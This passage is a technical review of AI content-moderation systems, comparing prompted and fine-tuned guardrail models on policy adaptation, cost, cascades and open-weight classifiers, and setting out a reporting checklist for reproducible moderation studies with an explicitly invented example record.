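If a platform that bans all nudity decides to allow it in paintings, it can add the exception to a prompted model's policy text. A fine-tuned model has learned from examples that label nude paintings as violations. Those examples probably all had the same instruction, so the model could reduce its loss without learning how the label depends on the instruction's wording. Adding the exception to the instruction may therefore have little effect. Ahmed and colleagues write that collecting data, labelling it and retraining typically takes weeks.

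In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a tuned model applies a policy it wasn't trained on. They used harmful images and edited copies in which only the harmful detail had changed, such as a weapon turned into a camera. Annotators labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. The table shows accuracy for L1, where there are no violations, and F1 for the other policies.

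| Trained on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The row of zeros comes from training data that no platform would use. Under L1 every correct answer is "safe", so the model learned to say "safe" to everything. The problem is milder in the other rows. Training on L4 lowered the model's L5 score by 12 points, while training on L5 changed its scores on the other policies by at most seven points. Piao and colleagues describe severe drops on L1 and L2 after training on L5, but the untuned model was already bad at both. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 120 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

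QwenGuard-7B, an existing safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 84.6 on the benchmark made for it, while untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.1. Across the five policies, however, QwenGuard-7B averaged only 32.8, while the untuned model averaged 48.7. QwenGuard-7B had also lost general skills. When asked to count the cars in a picture and answer with one letter, it wrote a safety assessment. A model trained on the same data with reinforcement learning kept its general skills but still averaged only 45.6 across the five policies.

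The untuned model's results also show that a prompted model can disobey its policy. It flagged more than half of the images under L1, although the policy allowed all of them. A team can edit a rule in minutes, but it still needs a small set of posts affected by the change to check that the model follows the new rule. Majumdar and colleagues note that how policy changes affect prompted models is still an open question.

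Some designs make a trained system easier to update. *Case as Judge* keeps a library of labelled posts, finds those most similar to a new post and classifies it by a vote among their labels. After a policy change, the platform edits the library instead of retraining the models. The paper tested this on 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose labels changed with the policy.

In the Meta study, one model described each advertisement and its web page in words, and a second model judged the descriptions. Training only the second model gave an F1 of 74.2% on legitimate advertisements, almost as good as training one model on everything. After a rule change, the platform would only have to retrain the second model, using text. This approach could also work with a hosted service that rejects pictures of people, because the training file would contain no pictures. It would work only if the first model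 did not refuse to mention the nudity or violence.

### Cost per item

Prompting with a long policy is expensive at scale. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 label 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. Replacing the detailed rules with example posts cost 2.7 times as much and gave nearly the same F1 on random posts (0.59, compared with 0.60).

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than proprietary ones. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that ByteDance trained to write video captions, which other models then use to make moderation decisions. It costs about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. On ByteDance's own test, the model's captions mentioned 54.3% of the rule-breaking details, nearly as many as Gemini's (55.1%) and far more than GPT-4.1's (36.1%).

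That price is only possible if the GPU, the chip that runs the model, stays busy. ByteDance's GPU handles 5.7 requests a second. If each request is one video, a million videos take about 49 hours, so $180 works out to roughly $3.70 an hour. Running the GPU all day then costs about $89, whether it processes 490,000 videos or none. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's price, $89 pays for about 26,000 videos. A platform with fewer daily uploads than that would pay less for Gemini, unless it collected videos and rented the GPU for a few hours at a time, which would delay moderation.

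Training UNIVID took 120 hours on 32 GPUs, which adds about $14,000 at the same hourly price. A platform would recover that sum after processing around 4.3 million videos with UNIVID instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Labels and engineers' salaries would raise the total considerably.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) shows that a self-hosted model can cost more and perform worse than a proprietary one. The researchers classified 1,500 videos for advertisers who wanted to avoid certain subjects. Llama 3.2 11B on a rented machine cost $459 and reached an F1 of 0.86. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $28 and reached 0.91, while human reviewers cost $974 and reached 0.98. Llama processed about ten times as many tokens as Gemini for the same videos, which the researchers attribute to its architecture and less efficient serving software. These models are now old, but a team could easily choose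 a newer open-weight model that also costs more and performs worse than a proprietary one.

### Sending only risky videos to the expensive model

A cascade uses a model that needs little compute to select the posts that a more compute-intensive model should examine. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that TikTok put into production. Its first stage, the router, converts each new video into a list of numbers and compares it with a bank of known high-risk videos. The router excludes 97.5% of uploads from further examination because they are not similar enough to those videos.

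The second stage, the ranker, is LLaVA, an open-weight vision-language model with a seven-billion-parameter language model inside. TikTok fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples, divided equally between general questions about images, video captions and moderation decisions. The ranker answers "yes" or "no", and the system turns the model's raw scores for those two tokens, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, into a number between 0 and 1:

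$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The operator can then choose a threshold for each violation, which a one-word answer from a hosted service doesn't allow.

On 50,000 videos that had passed the router, F1 at the best threshold was 61.3% for the tuned ranker, 36.8% for a conventional classifier and 31.3% for untuned LLaVA. The best training run took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Training in two phases scored almost as well (61.0%), and only the second phase, which took about 10.5 hours, used the moderation labels. The computing for a policy update can therefore be fairly quick, though the labelling may take longer.

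In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased automatic moderation actions by 41% and improved precision by 19%. It cost 1.5% as much as running the ranker on every video. All of these are TikTok's own measurements. The F1 scores also leave out every violation that the router discarded, and new kinds of harm are the most likely to be missing from its bank.

A hosted model could serve as the ranker. If it processed only 2.5% of a million uploads at Gemini 2.5 Pro's price, the bill would fall from $3,444 to $86. The platform would still have to build and pay for the router, but the saving weakens the cost argument for open weights. *GMP* supports a similar arrangement, in which cheaper models handle most routine posts.

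### Open-weight classifiers that read the policy

Some recent open-weight models can apply a new policy without retraining. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that answers one yes-or-no question about a text or an image, such as whether it promotes violence. The model calculates its score with the same formula as TikTok's ranker. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it runs on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

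The training data addresses the problem of an unchanging instruction by pairing the same content with different questions in many examples. A post that encourages arson gets a "yes" for violence and a "no" for a related harm it doesn't contain, so the model has to use the question to get both right. A team that tunes a hosted model could do the same by including several versions of its policy, each with the labels it requires. But Mistral used 54.1 million examples, and nobody knows how few would be enough.

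In the developers' comparisons, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, ahead of 77.6% for the next best model. It reached 91.3% on a text-only test of unfamiliar harm categories. It did much worse in an independent test by Majumdar and colleagues, who gave it Bluesky's policy. It flagged 34% of random posts, though only 2.7% were unsafe. It caught 96% of the violations, but its precision was 7% and its F1 was 13%, compared with an F1 of 35% for a general-purpose Mistral model. Shieldstral returns a score, so raising the threshold for flagging posts might help.

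NVIDIA's alternative is a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.81 on two benchmarks that combine images with text, compared with 0.68 for untuned Gemma 3. NVIDIA's model took 76 milliseconds to answer a request with an image, while Llama Guard 4 took 118. These are also the developers' own results. The model accepts only one image at a time and no video, and it is mainly meant to guard AI applications, so its performance may not carry over to social media posts.

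A larger general-purpose model may be the safer choice. With the full policy in the prompt, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached an F1 of 0.52 on the random Bluesky posts, against 0.60 for Gemini 3.5. Both had a recall of 0.67, so the gap comes from Gemma's extra false alarms, roughly ten per 1,000 posts. On posts similar to those Bluesky had already moderated, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.83. Running Gemma this way keeps the flexibility of prompting, and nobody can withdraw its weights.

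### Control over the model

Running a downloaded model avoids the provider's filters, account monitoring and screening of training data, but not refusals trained into the weights. Qwen2.5-VL tended to leave explicit details out of its captions of harmful images. Piao and colleagues had another open-weight model add the missing details and then trained Qwen on the corrected captions, so people who have the weights can at least fix the problem. ByteDance reports that proprietary models refused to caption 12.9% of videos.

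Licensing and compliance also affect the choice of open-weight model. ByteDance couldn't deploy one model because of compliance rules, and chose Mistral's model partly for its permissive licence. A team that runs its own model is responsible for security, updates and the legal handling of abuse material.

### When hosted tuning still makes sense

Hosted tuning is a good option when a platform's rules are stable and its moderators' past decisions contain distinctions that nobody has written down. It suits a platform with too few uploads to keep a GPU busy and no staff to run one. It is a better fit for images than for long videos, because a shorter prompt saves more on images. The provider also has to accept the training material. This rules out OpenAI for most of this work, and OpenAI is also closing fine-tuning altogether.

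Before paying for a training job, a team should try putting the full policy and a few well-chosen examples in the base model's prompt, and run an open-weight model on the same test set. If the tuned model beats both by more than the variation between repeated runs, tuning may be worth the slower policy changes. A platform that revises its rules every month and needs several weeks to retrain would spend much of its time enforcing outdated rules.

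The labelled posts are the part of the work most worth keeping. When the provider retires the base model, the team loses the tuned version but can train another model on the same posts if it has stored them with the policy in force when people labelled them.

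## What a study must report for others to repeat it

A moderation team that reads about a successful fine-tuning study will want to know whether it could get the same result. There are three ways to find out:

- Rerunning means sending the same items to the same tuned model. It checks the published scores and shows how much the answers vary.
- Retraining means starting a new job with the same base model, data and settings. It checks whether the description of the training is complete, and how much of the result was luck.
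- Confirming means testing the same claim with another model or other data. It shows whether the claim holds for more than one product and one test set.

### What a hosted service allows

Only the customer who ran the tuning job, or someone they give access to, can rerun a tuned hosted model. Outsiders can retrain it if they have the data and the provider still accepts jobs for that base model. Both options end when the provider retires the base model. Retraining usually ends first, because providers tend to stop accepting tuning jobs before they shut down the tuned models.

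The tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Arabic meme study won the contest, but it may already be impossible to check, since Google gave 16 October 2026 as the base model's earliest retirement date. Outsiders can still rerun the tuned Llama 3.2 that it beat, because AlDahoul and Zaki uploaded that model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Researchers can still confirm a finding after the model behind it is retired. Kmainasi and colleagues tuned a different model on different Arabic memes, and its macro F1 rose by 12.5 points. This supports the claim that tuning improves macro F1 on such memes, but not the claim that it reduces false alarms, because the model flagged more harmless memes after tuning than before.

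Researchers can also publish every answer so that others can always check their scores. The file needs each item's ID, the correct label, the model's raw answer and the finish reason. One-word labels are harmless, so a platform can release this file even if it has to keep the images private. Selvanayagam and Kurti saved the full text of every GPT-4o mini response in such a file, but their paper doesn't link to it. With the file, anyone could count how many of the refused memes were hateful, a number the paper doesn't give.

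### The reporting list

Each item in this list prevents a particular mistake, most of which have come up in the studies discussed so far.

| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Dated model version, region and dates of the runs | Testing a different model that has the same name |
| Exact prompts in training and use, with one complete training example | Crediting training with a gain that came from the prompt, or using the tuned model with an instruction it never saw |
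| Size of each split, items per class and who labelled them | Mistaking a change in the mix of items, or in the labellers' standards, for a change in the model |
| Items the provider rejected, by class | Describing a training set that the model never received in full |
| Number of copies of each class, and whether the split came first | Putting copies of training items in the test set, or misreading the model's probabilities |
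| Every hyperparameter, including defaults, and the checkpoint used | Assuming that "default" means the same value for two datasets |
| Thinking, temperature and media resolution | Blaming the training for a change in how the model runs |
| Safety setting for each category | Mistaking the filter's decisions for the model's |
| Refusals, blocks and other missing labels, by class, and how they were scored | Drawing opposite conclusions from the same answers |
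| Every training run, with confidence intervals | Mistaking luck for improvement |
| The base model's score under identical conditions | Comparing two setups and calling the difference the effect of tuning |
| Code and raw answers | Leaving scoring mistakes where nobody can find them |

A model's public name often doesn't identify the exact version a study used. AlDahoul and Zaki tested OpenAI's moderation tool under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which OpenAI can assign to a newer version. The dated name is in the title of OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A study should report the dates of its runs as well as the dated name, because a provider can change its fixed filters without changing the model.

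If the service doesn't disclose a value, the team should say so in the record, for example by writing "learning rate multiplier 1, underlying rate undisclosed". If the learning rate is simply missing, readers can't tell whether the team forgot to report it or never knew it.

Macro F1 has no simple formula for its standard error, so its confidence interval is commonly calculated with the bootstrap. For a test set of 1,000 images, a program draws 1,000 images from the set at random, allowing repeats, and calculates macro F1 on the draw. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two models, it scores both on the same draw each time and records the difference. This accounts for the many images that both models classify correctly.

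The bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from which images are in the test set. Measuring the variation that comes from training requires repeating the fine-tuning job, and the team should publish the results of every job. If the scores of identical jobs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of three will be about 0.85 points above the mean on average, and a paper that reports only its best job would include that chance difference in its claimed improvement.

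### Two studies checked against the list

The table applies the list to the Arabic meme study's tuned Gemini model and to the GPT-4o mini refusal study. The refusal study involved no training, so four rows apply to it only in part or not at all.

| Item | Arabic meme study | GPT-4o mini study |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, region, dates | "Gemini Flash 2.5" on Google's Vertex AI, with no dated version, region or run dates | "GPT-4o mini" through OpenAI's Python API, with no dated version or run dates |
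| Prompts | Instruction given, but no complete training example | Given in full for both stages |
| Splits, classes and labels | Split sizes given, but they don't match the stated total. No class counts for the memes | 500 memes from the public training file, with no list of which ones. Class counts are in the results |
| Rejected training items | Not reported | No training |
| Oversampling | Hateful memes nine times | No training |
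| Hyperparameters | Epochs, multiplier and adapter size, but no checkpoint | No training |
| Thinking, temperature, resolution | Thinking off for the tuned model. The rest missing | Temperature and image detail missing |
| Safety settings | Off for the tuned model, with no list of categories. Base model not stated | OpenAI describes no adjustable setting |
| Missing labels | Not reported | 144 refusals counted as hateful, with no split by class. Ten answers discarded because the software couldn't parse them |
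| Repeated runs and intervals | One result and no interval | One pass and no interval |
| Comparison under identical conditions | Base Gemini had a different prompt | The image-only test had a different prompt |
| Code and answers | Tuned Llama weights only | Neither |

One sentence each would fill most of these gaps. Repeating the runs and adding the missing comparison would have taken more work. The comparison, running base Gemini with the tuned model's short prompt, would have required only 606 more requests.

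The two prompts differed in the output they required as well as in how broadly they defined hate. The prompt for base Gemini required a description of the image, an English translation of the text, the context and a detailed analysis, all before the answer, while the tuned model's shorter prompt required only a classification. So the base model probably wrote out its reasoning and the tuned model probably didn't, which makes it even harder to tell what the training contributed.

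Readers also need a complete training example to reconstruct the training file. AlDahoul and Zaki state that Llama received both the image and the extracted text of each meme, but they don't say whether Gemini did. They spell the harmless label "no hate" in the prompt and "no_hate" elsewhere. If someone retrained the model with one spelling and scored it by exact match against the other, every harmless meme would count as an error.

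The paper gives much more detail about Llama's training, and those details reveal a difference between the two models. Llama trained for 150 steps, with four memes in each batch and four batches combined into each update. On one GPU, that comes to

$$150 \times 4 \times 4 = 2{,}400$$

memes, slightly more than one pass through the 2,143 in the training set. Gemini trained for three epochs on a file that repeated the hateful memes. If nine copies balanced the classes exactly, the file had about 3,850 memes, and Gemini trained on roughly 11,600 over the three epochs. Gemini's lead of about three points in macro F1 could partly come from nearly five times as much training. Even the Llama description is incomplete, because it doesn't include the adapter's rank.

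Selvanayagam and Kurti took their 500 memes from the public training file of the Hateful Memes Challenge because it includes the correct labels. Those labels may have been in GPT-4o mini's training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. Without a list of the 500 memes, someone repeating the study would have to draw a new sample and couldn't tell whether a different score came from the model or the memes. The paper identifies several refused memes by number, so anyone with access to the model can resend those.

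The researchers deserve credit for publishing how they scored refusals, but their rule affected the area under the ROC curve as well as accuracy. They gave every refusal a default confidence, so about 30% of the probabilities used to calculate that area came from them and not from the model.

### Model cards, datasheets and REFORMS

A team can build on several reporting standards that researchers proposed before fine-tuning hosted models became common. One is the model card, a short document published with a model, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes model cards as covering how a model was trained and on what data, how well it performs, and its strengths and weaknesses for particular uses.

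A customer who tunes a hosted model can fill in only part of a model card, because the provider may not disclose the architecture or the original training data. But model cards should also include separate results for different groups, and moderation studies should report these too. AlDahoul and Zaki describe six major groups of Arabic dialects and list the models' understanding of dialects as a limitation, but they give no scores by dialect. A platform serving mainly Moroccans can't tell from the overall score whether the model would work for its users.

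Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the Arabic memes would have made it clear that language models labelled the training set and people labelled a test set. But a datasheet describes the data before upload, so it wouldn't show that OpenAI had skipped every photograph with a face in it. A team also has to report what the provider rejected.

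REFORMS is the closest of the three to what a moderation study needs. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues first released it in 2023 as a checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. The questions cover sample sizes, how often each outcome occurs, uncertainty, whether the findings apply elsewhere, and leakage. Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, for example when researchers duplicate violations before splitting the data.

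The REFORMS checklist includes code and a description of the computing environment, so that others can rerun the analysis. With a hosted model, much of that environment belongs to the provider and can disappear. The checklist also covers missing values in the data, but a refusal is a missing output, which none of the three standards was designed to handle. A sensible approach is to use REFORMS for the whole study and add the model version, provider screening, safety settings and refusals from the list above.

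### OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material. It is the first model card for this kind of classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Although OpenAI built the classifier itself, rather than a customer tuning a hosted model, the card is a good test of what documentation can achieve, because outsiders can neither inspect the model nor legally collect the images needed to test it.

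The card covers most of what a user needs to set a threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues found that it describes the architecture, intended use, categories and training data, and explains the trade-off between precision and recall in detail. It also describes how OpenAI removed duplicates. ROOST adds that the card reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. Some of this praise comes from people close to the project. ROOST built the classifier into its free moderation software for the launch, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works with ROOST.

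Knowing the training data helps users predict a classifier's mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from those that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit.

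The most valuable disclosure is an unflattering breakdown of detection rates by race. The classifier detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed those images 2.5 to 4 times as often. An overall detection rate could easily have hidden this gap. If 10% of the images were tagged as Black and the classifier detected 88% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 85%, which looks acceptable.

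The gap between 61.3% and 84.5% is also too large to dismiss as chance, unless the groups were tiny. Even with 100 images in each group, it would be nearly four standard errors. The results don't explain the cause, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. But the results do show that a platform shouldn't treat a low score as proof that an image is harmless.

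Other figures in OpenAI's announcement are harder to use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct. That could mean precision rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%, and those two cases would require very different numbers of reviewers.

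Early users supplied three more figures. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which measures neither because bans also depend on company policy. The figures come from different material and can't be combined into one score.

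Outsiders can't fully repeat this study in any of the three ways. Organisations that OpenAI approves can run the classifier on their own uploads, which could confirm how it performs on live traffic, but they can't rerun OpenAI's test on the original images. Retraining would require a collection of abuse images that is illegal for almost anyone to hold. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started research on the accuracy of such tools. An organisation with the legal right to hold the images could run every company's classifier on the same set and publish only the scores. Until one does, readers have to take OpenAI's numbers on trust.

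OpenAI's documentation of its general moderation tool is much weaker for images. The information sheet, dated June 2026, lists 13 categories of harm, six of which accept images. The score for each category covers only text and comes from tests run in September 2024, so a platform that wants to know how well the tool recognises violent photographs has to test that itself. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which average precision over different levels of recall, and they range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The sheet includes a warning about possible bias towards some demographic groups but no scores by group.

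### A completed record for an invented study

Suppose a photo-sharing site fine-tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash to recognise graphic violence. Everything in this record is invented, including the version number.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, region and dates | gemini-3.5-flash-001, tuned in the European Union on 9–11 November 2026 and tested on 12 November |
| Prompt in training and use | "Does this image break the rule against graphic violence? Answer violent or acceptable." |
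| Training output | The single word "violent" or "acceptable" |
| Training set | 2,400 images: 240 violent, 2,160 acceptable |
| Validation set | 600 images: 60 violent, 540 acceptable |
| Test set | 1,000 images: 100 violent, 900 acceptable |
| Labels | Two moderators per image, with a third deciding disagreements. The first two agreed on 93% |
| Rejected by the provider | 12 training images (9 violent, 3 acceptable), all damaged files |
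| Oversampling | Three copies of each violent training image, made after the split, for 2,850 examples per epoch. Reposts kept in the same set |
| Hyperparameters | Three epochs, learning rate multiplier 1 (underlying rate undisclosed), adapter size 8. Batch size undisclosed, but 57 steps per epoch suggest about 50 |
| Checkpoint | Third epoch, which had the highest macro F1 on the validation set in every job |
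| Running conditions | Thinking minimal, temperature 0, media resolution high, for base and tuned models alike |
| Safety settings | OFF for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content in every request |
| Missing labels | All were refusals, with no blocks. Scored as errors, and sent to a moderator in practice |
| Repeated runs | Three tuning jobs with the same data and settings. Each model received the test set once |
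| Results by group | The first tuned model caught 58 of 70 violent photographs and 23 of 30 violent drawings |
| Released material | Code, plus the ID, correct label, raw answer and finish reason for all 5,000 test requests. Images withheld for privacy |

The site also tested the base model with its full policy in the prompt, because that is the realistic alternative to tuning.

| System | Violent images caught (of 100) | Violent images refused | Acceptable images flagged (of 900) | Acceptable images refused | Macro F1 |
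|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, same prompt | 62 | 18 | 50 | 4 | 77.2% |
| Base model, full policy | 74 | 12 | 38 | 3 | 83.4% |
| Tuned model, first job | 81 | 2 | 27 | 1 | 87.7% |
| Tuned model, second job | 78 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 87.1% |
| Tuned model, third job | 83 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 87.4% |

Readers can apply another scoring rule to these counts, such as excluding refusals. The base model with the same prompt then scores 80.0% and the first tuned model 88.1%, so the gain from tuning falls from 10.5 points to 8.1.

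With refusals counted as errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.5-point gain runs from 6.2 to 14.8 points. The first tuned model leads the base model given the full policy in a long prompt by only 4.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.3. The site can claim that tuning improved on the short prompt, but it should test a larger number of violent images before deciding whether to pay for tuning or keep the long prompt.
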